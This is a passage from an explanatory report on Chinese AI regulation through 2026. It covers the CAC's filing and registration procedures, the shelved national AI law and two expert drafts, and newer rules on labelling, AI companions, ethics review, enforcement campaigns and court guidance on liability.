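| Basis | 2022 algorithm rules, extended by the two later rules | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, with technical standards | CAC notices |
| Typical applicant | Provider or technical supporter | Company offering its own or a substantially changed model to the public | Company whose product directly calls a filed model |
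| Main content | Description of the algorithm and a self-assessment | Training data, tests of answers and refusals, safety measures | The operator, the model it calls, the service and its safety measures |
| Handled by | National or provincial CAC | National CAC, through local offices | Local CAC |
| Latest total | 5,822 algorithms (November 2025) | 1,245 services (31 October 2026) | 955 applications or functions (31 October 2026) |

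Both of the newer procedures have grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are those figures minus the 2025 additions. Zhu and Lü give the April figures, which agree with the additions in two CAC notices. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry records 72 and 49 in March and April. The August figures come from *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news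 outlet 第一财经.

Registrations have sped up the most. Local offices registered 95 applications in the first four months of 2026 and 224 in September and October. An enforcement campaign against companies that had failed to file or register began in April 2026 and probably caused much of the increase.

The growth is uneven across the country. Beijing had about 30 percent of all filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Filings also increasingly cover AI built into devices. Ten of the services filed between July and October 2026 run on mobile phones, and 第一财经 reported in November that Apple had completed filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

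The algorithm registry is much larger, with about 5,080 entries on generative AI in November 2025, compared with 1,183 under the two newer procedures combined a month later. Part of the gap is expected, because one service can use several algorithms and technical supporters also file. Some of it may come from companies that filed an algorithm but not the service built on it.

### Two writing assistants

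Suppose two companies each offer a writing assistant to the public in mainland China. Company A downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are publicly available), fine-tunes it (trains it further) on examples of good writing, and runs it on its own servers. Company B sends its users' requests to a filed model through an API and does not change the model.

| Duty | Company A | Company B |
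|---|---|---|
| Generative AI service filing | Yes, in all likelihood | No, while it only calls the filed model |
| Application registration | No | Yes |
| Algorithm filing | Yes, as a provider | Probably, as a provider; its supplier files too |
| Full tests of training data and answers | Yes | The supplier's task |
| Labels on generated text | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility for content | Yes | Yes, alongside its supplier |
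| Display of model name and number | Yes | Yes |

Both companies must also protect what users enter, handle complaints and act on illegal content. Their algorithm filings overlap with the newer procedures, because each covers who runs the service, what it does and how the company controls its risks. But the 2022 rules let both companies file their algorithms up to 10 working days after launch, while Zhu and Lü describe service filing and registration as steps to complete before launch.

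Company A's main difficulty will probably be the training data. TC260-003 and the national standard define training data to include the data used in the original training, and open-weight developers rarely release all of it. Neither document's requirements explain how A should sample data it has never had.

TC260-003 requires a company that builds on someone else's foundation model to use one that is already on file, which would rule out a foreign open-weight model that nobody had filed in China. The main requirements of the national standard do not repeat this clause. Zhu and Lü treat running an unfiled open model as a case for full service filing, so A may now be able to use one if it takes on the whole assessment. Regulators have not publicly settled the point.

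The supplier's filing allows Company B to register but does not replace registration. If the supplier's model is not on file, B cannot use the lighter registration route. Zhu and Lü describe a company that assumed its supplier's filing was enough, but local inspectors told it to complete a filing or registration.

If either company offered its assistant only to its own employees, it would need neither service filing nor registration.

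No public rule sets a threshold for how much fine-tuning changes a filed model's status. The lawyers Zhu and Lü think that writing prompts, arranging a sequence of tasks, connecting the model to a company's documents or setting an output format will not normally change it. Substantial training or structural changes can change it if they leave the company with a model service that it controls itself. Zhu and Lü suggest considering four things together: whether the model's parameters have changed, whether its abilities have changed substantially, whether the company controls the model independently, and who is responsible for its output.

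These factors sometimes conflict. Suppose B uploads a few thousand sample letters to its supplier's fine-tuning service. The parameters change, but the assistant may only become a little more formal, and the supplier still runs the model. B could reasonably argue for registration, while a cautious official could ask for a full filing. Until the CAC sets a test, B's safest course is to ask the local CAC office before fine-tuning. The uncertainty also gives companies a reason to adapt models with prompts and documents, even where fine-tuning would work better.

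### Filing or licence

The Interim Measures are a department rule, so they cannot create a licence. If the generative AI service filing is in effect a licence, regulators have exceeded their powers.

In practice it comes close. A company applies and submits test results, and Sheehan reported that regulators accept the filing only once they are satisfied. App stores can also reject a deep synthesis app that has no filing. In a March 2026 guide for AI companies seeking investment, the law firm Han Kun listed model filing among the "entry thresholds" for doing business, along with algorithm filing and the licence for commercial websites (汉坤, 2026). The firm warned that compliance gaps could hold up a deal.

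Beijing's internet regulator also offered companies one-to-one help with filing and cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is somewhat longer than the 30 working days regulators have to answer an algorithm filing. The Interim Measures set no time limit.

The wording of the Measures, however, supports the view that the filing is not a licence. The draft required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch. The final Article 17 requires them only to carry one out, with no reference to launch. Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain a licence where a law or administrative regulation calls for one, which implies that filing and licensing are separate. Companies also run the tests themselves and can report that they have met only part of the standard.

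The large number of filings is weaker evidence against the licence view. An agency can grant a licence to almost every applicant, and the CAC's notices do not show how many companies it turned away or persuaded to withdraw.

Under the 2022 algorithm rules, complete materials are enough for a filing. The generative AI service filing is a licence in substance if a company that has submitted complete and honest documents still cannot lawfully launch its service until the CAC agrees. The available evidence suggests that this is usually so. The argument is weaker for application registration, where the service relies on a model that has already passed, although local offices could also use registration as a licence.

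The licensing law entitles rejected applicants to written reasons and lets them challenge the decision. A company whose generative AI filing stalls has no clear right to either, because officially it never applied for a licence.

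## 2023–2025: the first plan for an AI law and why it was dropped

While the CAC was building its filing systems, the State Council was planning an AI law. It listed a "draft AI law" in its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it left the bill out and promised only to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI". The NPC Standing Committee never named an AI law in its own plans for those years.

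### What the plans listed

According to Chambers, the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 called for "preliminary legal, ethical and policy frameworks" for AI by 2025. Either a single law or several separate rules could meet this goal, and Chambers considers that the separate rules had largely met it by the end of 2025.

The State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 legislative work plan, which was released on 6 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023). The plan's annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills due to go to the Standing Committee and the ministries drafting each of them. The AI law is among 34 other bills that the government was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), for which the annex names no drafters.

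Some news reports overstated the plan. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the government would submit a draft that year, and Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, also said the plan included a submission. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was closer to the plan's text, reporting that the government was preparing a draft. Readers who expected a bill within months later had reason to think the government had changed course more sharply than the plans show.

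The Standing Committee had released its own plan eight days before the State Council did. The Standing Committee's plan listed 25 preparatory projects, none of which was a new AI law, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023).

In September 2023 the Standing Committee published a legislative plan for its whole term, which ends in 2028. Such plans need approval from the Communist Party's central leadership. None of the plan's 130 projects is an AI law (NPC Observer, 2023). The plan mentions AI only in a general clause after the 79 highest-priority projects. This clause lets the Standing Committee schedule other bills "at the appropriate time" if they are needed for purposes such as national security, defence or the "healthy development of artificial intelligence".

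The Standing Committee used the same phrase in its yearly plans. In the 2024 plan, it told the bodies concerned to continue research and drafting for projects on taxation, internet governance and the "healthy development" of AI, and it repeated the instruction almost word for word in the 2025 plan. There was no titled AI bill among the preparatory bills. NPC Observer (2024) explains that preparatory bills will most likely pass eventually but have lower priority for now.

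The State Council kept the draft AI law in its legislative plan for another year, but again only as a law in preparation. Wininger (2024) reported in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* that the plan of 9 May 2024 contained 21 bills to submit and 30 administrative regulations.

The change came with the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). The plan's only sentence on AI, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"), ends a paragraph on science, education and culture. The annex assigns drafters to 16 bills and lists 25 more in preparation, but does not mention AI.

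| Date | Plan | Words on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Standing Committee, yearly | No AI law | – |
| June 2023 | State Council, yearly | "draft AI law" | In preparation |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee, to 2028 | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | General clause, no titled bill |
| May 2024 | Standing Committee, yearly | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Research and drafting, no titled bill |
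| May 2024 | State Council, yearly | "draft AI law" | In preparation |
| May 2025 | Standing Committee, yearly | "healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Research and drafting, no titled bill |
| May 2025 | State Council, yearly | "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" | In the main text, not in the annex |

The 2025 wording does not rule out an AI law, because "legislative work" can mean one law, several laws, amendments to existing laws or administrative regulations. Nor does a missing title prove that the government has given up on a bill. The law on pharmacists also disappeared from the State Council's 2025 list, although it is among the top 79 projects in the Standing Committee's plan to 2028. The State Council published the 2025 plan in abridged form, and the full text may contain more.

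### Two expert drafts

The government has never published a draft AI law, and it is unclear whether a complete draft existed. Two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes these as competing responses to the State Council's proposal of June 2023.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released its model law in August 2023. The English text, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles. Version 2.0, published jointly with several universities and legal institutes, followed on 16 April 2024. According to the US law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the new version clearly separated AI that needs a licence from AI that needs only registration, so that heavy compliance duties would not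 unsettle the industry.

Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the other group. Its draft appeared on 16 March 2024, and Georgetown's CSET translated it. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) attributes the draft to seven law schools, but one of the seven drafters listed in the translation, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed think tank. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles, 18 of them on support for the industry, such as public computing power, data and tax credits. The first version of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft has eight such articles.

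| Question | Academy's model law, version 1.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a permit? | AI on a "negative list" | Only AI that a law or administrative regulation already makes subject to a licence |
| Who must file or register? | Every other provider | Providers of "critical AI", and others where laws and regulations require it |
| Who regulates? | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, under a coordination mechanism |
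| Who has to prove fault? | A company that has breached its duties must prove it was not at fault | Providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault |
| Is open-source AI exempt? | No | Yes, if it is free |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

Both drafts would have raised the maximum fine far above the 100,000 yuan that a ministry can ordinarily impose under its own rule. Fifty million yuan is 500 times that limit.

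### What would have happened to the filings

The Academy's model law would have replaced today's uncertain mixture of filing and approval with an open licence for types of AI on a "negative list". The National AI Office would have drawn up the list by weighing how important each type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole it. This test does not clearly cover harm from a system that works as its owner intended.

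A company would need a permit before developing a listed product, not only before launching one. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need qualified staff, safety controls, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The office would have 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for the full review, which it could extend by 10. It would have to give written reasons for any refusal.

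Companies have no clear right to such reasons under the current generative AI service filing. Under the timetable, processing a complete application would take about ten weeks at most, close to the two-month average Beijing's regulator reported for the existing filing.

AI outside the negative list would need only a filing. The model law copies this procedure closely from the 2022 algorithm rules, including the main deadlines and the fine for using false materials to obtain a filing.

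The model law would have required many more providers to file, however, because it has no public-opinion test. It defines a provider as anyone who supplies AI commercially, or to the public for any purpose. A company that sells fault-detection software to factories does not have to file today, but would have had to under the model law.

The law's effect on public chatbots would have depended on a list that had not been written. If chatbots were on it, their developers would have needed a true licence. If not, companies could have launched first and filed afterwards, which is easier than the present review of generative AI services. The office would have had to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, but until then companies could not have known whether the law would help or hurt them.

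The scholars' draft starts from the opposite presumption, that AI needs no permission unless a higher rule requires it. Its extra duties apply to "critical AI", which has three main forms:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use, which the draft leaves for regulators to set

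Regulators would identify critical AI and notify its providers, who would have seven working days to register on a national platform. These providers would also need a dedicated security team, a named person in charge and an annual risk assessment. Providers of ordinary AI would have to assess the risks before launch, but could do so themselves and keep the report for three years without submitting it.

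The draft is less clear about what would have happened to the existing filing duties. Other AI would register where "laws and regulations" require it. In Chinese legal drafting, "regulations" usually excludes department rules, which are the basis for the current filing duties. On that reading, the State Council would have had to put those duties into an administrative regulation or let them lapse. The drafters may have intended a broader meaning.

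A company that offers the public a writing assistant built on a fine-tuned open-weight model probably needs the full generative AI review today. Under the model law, it would file after launch, unless writing assistants were on the negative list. Under a strict reading of the scholars' draft, it would assess its own risks without registering anything.

### Regulators, liability and open source

The Academy's group wanted one agency to write the rules, issue permits, investigate incidents and punish violations. This would have given companies one main office to deal with, but taken power from the CAC and the ministries that now issue AI rules jointly. Zhang and colleagues avoided this conflict by leaving each department in charge of AI within its own field, with a coordination mechanism above them to guide strategy and common standards. Their version would have been easier for the ministries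 to accept, but would have done less to reduce overlapping duties.

The scholars' draft distinguishes more sharply between high and low risks in its liability rules. A diagnostic system that harmed a patient would probably count as critical AI because it affects a person's life, so the provider would have to pay unless it could prove that it was not at fault. If a writing assistant harmed someone's reputation, the victim would have to show that the provider had neglected a duty under the law. A user who was at fault would also be liable, and a provider that ignored a victim's notice would share liability for the additional damage. The draft allows punitive damages in serious cases where a company knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing.

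The Academy's model law applies a single liability rule to all AI. A developer or provider that has failed in its legal duties must pay for damage its system causes unless it proves that it was not at fault. Both drafts let prosecutors and consumer organisations sue on behalf of large numbers of people, and both reduce or waive punishment for companies with effective compliance systems.

The first version of the model law encourages open-source platforms and communities but gives open-source developers no exemption. Developers of foundation models, open or closed, would have to set up an independent body of mostly outside members to supervise their work, and to stop serving customers who seriously broke the law. A developer that has released a model's weights can hardly cut off such customers, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model.

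Zhang and colleagues went much further for open source. Their Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law, along with scientific research and personal use. Article 90 frees providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability for what others build with those models. Read literally, Article 95 would let a developer exempt even a very large foundation model by releasing it free of charge. The draft does not define "open-source" or specify whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a model's weights but charges for access to the same model on its servers. Several leading Chinese developers do both, so this would have been a large gap.

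The scholars' draft would also have let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, an exemption the existing rules did not provide. The new use had to differ from the original one and not unreasonably harm the owner, and developers had to mark the source clearly.

### The early debate on timing

Supporters of an early law pointed first to how fast the industry was developing. In June 2023, legal and AI experts told Global Times that China urgently needed a law covering research, supply chains and applications. McLellan and colleagues give a different reason, that the State Council wanted a unified approach. Companies facing overlapping filing procedures might have wanted one too.

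The existing rules ranked low in the legal system, carried small fines and were of limited use in court, which strengthened the case for a national law. The 2022 algorithm rules also set no specific penalties for violating their worker protections, and a national law could add real ones. The scholars' draft, for example, would have barred employers from dismissing workers solely on the basis of AI.

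Wang Hongyu made the fullest official argument for waiting at a conference on internet law in Beijing on 11 July 2024, two months after the State Council had listed the draft AI law for the second time. Wang headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which does much of the legislature's drafting and legal research. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) recorded the speech.

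Wang accepted that AI carried risks for intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them. Wang argued that too much emphasis on safety could make the industry stagnate and China lose its competitive position. In Wang's words, failing to develop was the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全).

Wang also compared the Chinese, American and European approaches, and argued that China should not blindly follow other countries but should make laws that fit its strategy for competition between major powers. In 2023 Feng had described the planned law as part of a race with the EU and the United States to write rules, but a year later Wang cited the same rivalry as a reason for caution.

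Instead of one early law, Wang proposed to work in stages:

1. Courts and lawmakers would first interpret existing laws flexibly, for example on the use of copyrighted works to train large models.
2. Local governments or the State Council would receive authority to make rules for particular uses, as China had done with connected vehicles.
3. Where the industry urgently needed new law, legislators would pass "small, fast, and nimble" laws or amend existing ones.

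A general AI law would still have a place in this scheme. Wang wanted it to deal with common and fundamental questions and to fit with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Serious abuses of AI could call for changes to the criminal law.

Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 to illustrate the danger of acting too early. The Act made a person walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and many people blame it for holding back the British car industry. The comparison is a stronger argument against a strict early law, such as one that required permits before research could start, than against the scholars' draft, which would have kept licences to a minimum and made training data easier to use.

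The European comparison also relied more on prediction than on experience. The EU published the final text of its AI Act on 12 July 2024, the day after the speech, and most of its duties were not due to apply until later, so Wang could cite the Act's length and complexity but not yet its effect on companies.

Acting in stages can solve individual problems quickly, but each small law or new rule adds to the overlapping duties that had made a unified law attractive. The recorded summary of the speech does not address this drawback.

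### Explaining the change in 2025

The State Council's 2025 plan gives no reason for leaving out the draft AI law. Under its general guidance on reforms, departments should try out measures first where conditions are not ready for a law, and legislators can amend several laws together where a reform affects them all. Both provisions suit AI, but they apply to every subject in the plan.

Wang's speech is the closest thing to an official explanation, although it came ten months earlier. Geopolitechs notes that a speech of this kind needs the commission's approval, so it probably reflected more than Wang's personal view. The Standing Committee's 2025 plan also fits Wang's third stage, because it scheduled an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law for a first reading that year while AI legislation remained in preparation. Geopolitechs inferred from the speech that China would not pass an AI law for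 at least two to three years, and more than two years have since passed without one.

The Standing Committee's plan to 2028 suggests another explanation, which no official has confirmed. The party leadership had approved the phrase "healthy development of artificial intelligence" in that plan in September 2023, and the plan included no AI law. When the State Council adopted similar wording in 2025, it may have been bringing its own plan into line with the legislature's. If so, the change looks less like a sudden decision to drop the law. But this does not explain why the State Council still listed the bill in May 2024, eight months after the Standing Committee's plan appeared.

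Outside observers have mostly described a change of method. Chambers writes that legislative work "pivoted" from a standalone law towards promoting AI within the existing legal system, while research into a unified law continued. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a broader pattern in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Under what the government calls "trigger-based regulation", the state lets a technology develop and often delays sweeping legislation until the technology's problems become visible, systematic and politically important. She sees the same tolerance in China's treatment of generative AI, and warns that sharp changes of direction can frighten investors.

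This account fits the history of the algorithm rules, which followed years of public anger over news feeds and delivery work. It fits generative AI less well, because the CAC published draft rules within five months of ChatGPT's release. Regulators quickly issued rules that they could later revise, and the government was slow only with the law. Angela Zhang was writing about Chinese technology policy as a whole, not about the decision to remove the AI law from the 2025 plan.

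Disagreement over who would be in charge may also have played a part. The Academy's group wanted a new national office, while the other scholars wanted to keep the existing departments, and a government draft would have had to settle the question. The State Council never publicly named a ministry to draft the AI law, but this is weak evidence of a dispute because it named no drafters for the other 33 preparatory bills in 2023 either.

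The State Council returned to the subject in its 2026 plan, promising to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, as reported in MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

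## 2025–2026: more separate rules, an amended statute and stricter enforcement

The State Council dropped the draft AI law from its list in May 2025, but regulators kept writing separate rules. Over the next 14 months, rules on facial recognition, labels for AI-generated content, ethics review and AI companions took effect. The NPC Standing Committee also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. By April 2026, the law firm Han Kun thought China's system of AI regulation had largely taken shape.

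| Text | Date | Legal rank | Main content | Effect on filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Notice from four agencies, below a department rule | Visible labels and labels in file metadata | Add material to existing filings |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force 1 January 2026 | Law | State support for AI and closer supervision | None |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | In force 2 April 2026 | Joint document of ten departments, probably below a department rule | Ethics review of AI research and development | Add a separate review |
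| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance, below a department rule | No penalties of their own | Cannot create a licence; existing filings apply |
| Human-like AI measures | In force 15 July 2026 | Department rule | Limits on emotional dependence; protection of minors | Reuse algorithm filing and security assessment, with new user thresholds |

### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling measures have been in force since September 2025, as Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* notes. They specify how to apply the marks and labels that the Deep Synthesis Provisions already required, and they extend labelling duties to the platforms where the content spreads.

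A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a line at the start or end of a text, a spoken notice in an audio clip, or words on an image or at the opening of a video. A hidden label goes into the file's metadata, information stored with the file that viewers do not normally see. It records that AI produced the content, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. According to Chambers, the rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

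Social media platforms must then check the metadata of what users upload. If they find a hidden label, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect other traces of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content.

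The hidden label is easy to lose because a screenshot of an image does not carry over the original metadata. The measures also allow a provider to give a user a file without the visible label on request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but a platform that receives a file whose labels have been removed can rely only on its own detection tools.

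The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures by notice, not by the numbered order that ministries use for department rules. A notice cannot create fines, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws and rules. A mandatory national standard sets the format of the labels. Companies add their labelling materials to the algorithm filing and security assessment they already carry out, so they do not have to file anything separately. App stores must check those materials before they list an app that generates content.

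The 2025 rules on facial recognition went further by adding a separate filing requirement. Chambers reports that an organisation storing the facial data of more than 100,000 people must register with the local cyberspace regulator. Unlike the public-opinion test for algorithms, this threshold is a number that a company can check.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee adopted the amendment in October 2025. According to Chambers, this was the first time a Chinese statute had included provisions to promote the safe development of AI. The new Article 20 has two paragraphs, and the state is the subject of both.

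Under the first paragraph, the state is to support basic research and work on key technologies such as algorithms, and to promote infrastructure, including training data and computing power. It is also to improve ethical norms for AI, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. Under the second, the state supports using AI and other new technologies to protect networks.

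Article 20 therefore requires nothing of companies and has no penalty attached. Its clauses on ethics, risk and supervision come closest to a command, but they are addressed to the government and do not specify an agency, a deadline or a procedure.

The amendment may still be useful to rule drafters, because a ministry can cite its sentence on AI supervision as the basis for a new duty. The human-like AI measures, issued three months after the amendment took effect, list the Cybersecurity Law first among the laws they implement, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This benefit is probably small, since the CAC had already cited the same law for its earlier AI rules.

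The amendment's general provisions matter more to AI companies, including chatbot operators, than its article on AI. They raised the highest fine to 10 million yuan, which is 100 times the most a ministry can ordinarily impose under its own rule. This fine can apply, for example, when a network operator fails to stop the spread of illegal content and the consequences are especially serious.

### AI companions

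The Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services are the most substantial AI rule of 2026. The CAC issued the 32 articles on 10 April with the NDRC, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator, and they took effect on 15 July. The newspaper group Nandu called the measures a new example of "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026). Wang Hongyu had used the same phrase in the 2024 speech, but he was describing statutes, whereas the measures are a department rule.

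The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft, as Chambers quotes it, referred to emotional interaction without the word "sustained". The final text also excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

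Article 8 forbids seven kinds of conduct. Providers may not offer minors a virtual relative or a virtual partner. They may not flatter users excessively, lead them into emotional dependence at the expense of their real relationships, or emotionally manipulate them into making unreasonable decisions. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) adds that the article forbids content that encourages or glorifies suicide and self-harm, and forbids coaxing users into revealing secrets or private information.

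Companies also may not design these products with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or getting them addicted. They must be able to detect over-dependence, and must remind users who show signs of it, for example with a pop-up window, that they are talking to a machine. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also points to stronger protection for elderly users. The measures do encourage some companions, including those for older people and childcare.

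Most of the procedure follows existing rules, under which providers file their algorithms and label what their services generate. The measures also require a security assessment and specify more clearly than before when one is needed. Among other cases, a provider with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send its assessment report to the provincial cyberspace regulator, Nandu reports. Regulators will support a "sandbox" platform where companies can test products under supervision.

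A company that builds an AI companion on another firm's filed model and attracts 150,000 monthly users would have to register the application, and probably file its algorithm, even without the new measures. The measures add the assessment report, the reminders, and limits on what the companion may be or do. A writing assistant built on the same model would face none of these additional requirements unless users came to treat it as a friend and the company encouraged them to.

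That last possibility is the main objection to the measures. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, doubts that regulators can define the measures' scope by type of service, because a general chatbot can also create emotional dependence. Zhang cites a February 2026 review of 71 news reports, which described 36 mental health crises connected with generative AI chatbots, including suicides. News reports are a poor guide to how common such cases are, but they do show that the danger is not limited to products sold as companions. Whether the measures cover a general assistant depends on what "sustained emotional interaction" means, and that is as hard to measure as the flattery and dependence they ban.

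A general AI law could address this by imposing duties wherever a risk, such as emotional dependence, appears. It would then need to exempt the many services where the risk is low, as the exclusions in the current measures are meant to do.

### Ethics review and AI agents

Ten departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026, effective the same day. The industry ministry and other departments had published a draft in August 2025. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the Han Kun lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the measures as turning abstract principles into a procedure that institutions can carry out and others can check.

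The measures build on general rules from 2023 about ethics in science and technology, which require institutions doing sensitive research to have an ethics committee. Those rules also send some projects to outside experts for a second review. Three kinds of AI work are on that list:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
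- highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health

The second kind closely resembles the CAC's test for algorithm filing, so a company with such a product may describe much the same risks to an ethics committee, outside experts and the CAC.

Ethics review also covers work that the filing requirements do not. The generative AI measures exempt a laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public, but ethics review applies to the research itself. It is therefore one of the few Chinese procedures that can apply to a powerful model before anyone outside the laboratory uses it.

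The measures' legal rank is less certain. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine Outlook Weekly, lists them among department rules. Han Kun's lawyers write that the departments "printed and distributed" (印发) them, which is how lower-ranking documents are usually issued. If the measures are a lower-ranking document, they cannot create fines.

The guidelines on AI agents had appeared by 12 May 2026, when Sun (2026) discussed them and the State Council's new legislative plan in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. An agent is software that carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf, such as comparing flights and booking one. The government has good reason to guide the industry, because its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for an application rate above 90 percent for new smart devices and agents by 2030.

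Guidelines cannot create licences or penalties, so the binding duties on agents come from other rules. Zhu and Lü include agents among the products that may need generative AI service filing or application registration when a company offers them to the public. Those procedures mainly cover training data and answers, but a booking agent can also do harm through an action, such as buying the wrong ticket, even if everything it writes is acceptable.

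More rules of this kind are coming. The CAC has consulted the public on draft rules on digital humans, and the industry ministry has published a system of standards for humanoid robots, according to Duan and colleagues. An animated companion could fall under the rules on digital humans, human-like interaction, deep synthesis and generative AI at the same time.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

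The CAC runs regular enforcement campaigns under the name *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". In April 2026 it began one against the misuse of AI applications. The first phase prioritized companies that had not completed the filing or registration required for their models. Local offices inspected companies at the same time.

Zhu and Lü give these totals for the first phase:

| Action | Total |
|---|---|
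| Websites, apps, agents and other AI products dealt with | More than 14,000 |
| Items of illegal or harmful information removed | More than 6 million |
| Accounts dealt with | More than 26,000 |
| AI-related goods taken off sale | More than 1,300 |

The campaign dealt with about ten times as many products as were on the lists of filed services and registered applications, which had a combined 1,398 entries on 30 April. The campaign's total of 14,000 includes products that broke other rules, and Zhu and Lü do not say how many were unfiled or unregistered. "Dealt with" (处置) is a broad term that could cover anything from an order to correct a fault to a shutdown.

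The campaign shows that regulators can act on a large scale under low-ranking rules. The small fines in those rules matter less when an agency can have an app removed or a service suspended, since either can cost a company far more than 100,000 yuan. It is less clear how well this works for the companies affected, because the generative AI measures do not mention application registration. A company ordered to stop for lack of registration could reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

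### What the Supreme People's Court decided about fault

Filings and campaigns do little for people already harmed by an AI system. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a 24-article opinion on how courts should handle AI-related disputes. The court said it had made full use of existing laws, such as the Civil Code and the laws on copyright and personal information, because China had no special AI law.

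Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classifies the opinion as a judicial policy document, which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation but carries considerable weight with judges. It does not create new law. Lower courts needed the guidance. Jiang Peishan (2026), writing for the court's newspaper in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports that one court cleared the provider in the country's first case over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, while another held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

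Under Article 3, a person who sues over harm from AI must normally show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law sets a stricter rule. Judges are to consider how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risk was. They are also to consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

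Victims may find fault hard to prove, because the company holds most of the evidence about its model. Both expert drafts of an AI law would have helped them by making some companies prove that they were not at fault. Neither the court nor the CAC can make this change alone, since the Civil Code allows presumed fault only where a law provides for it. A national AI law could therefore change the outcome of cases by shifting the burden of proof.

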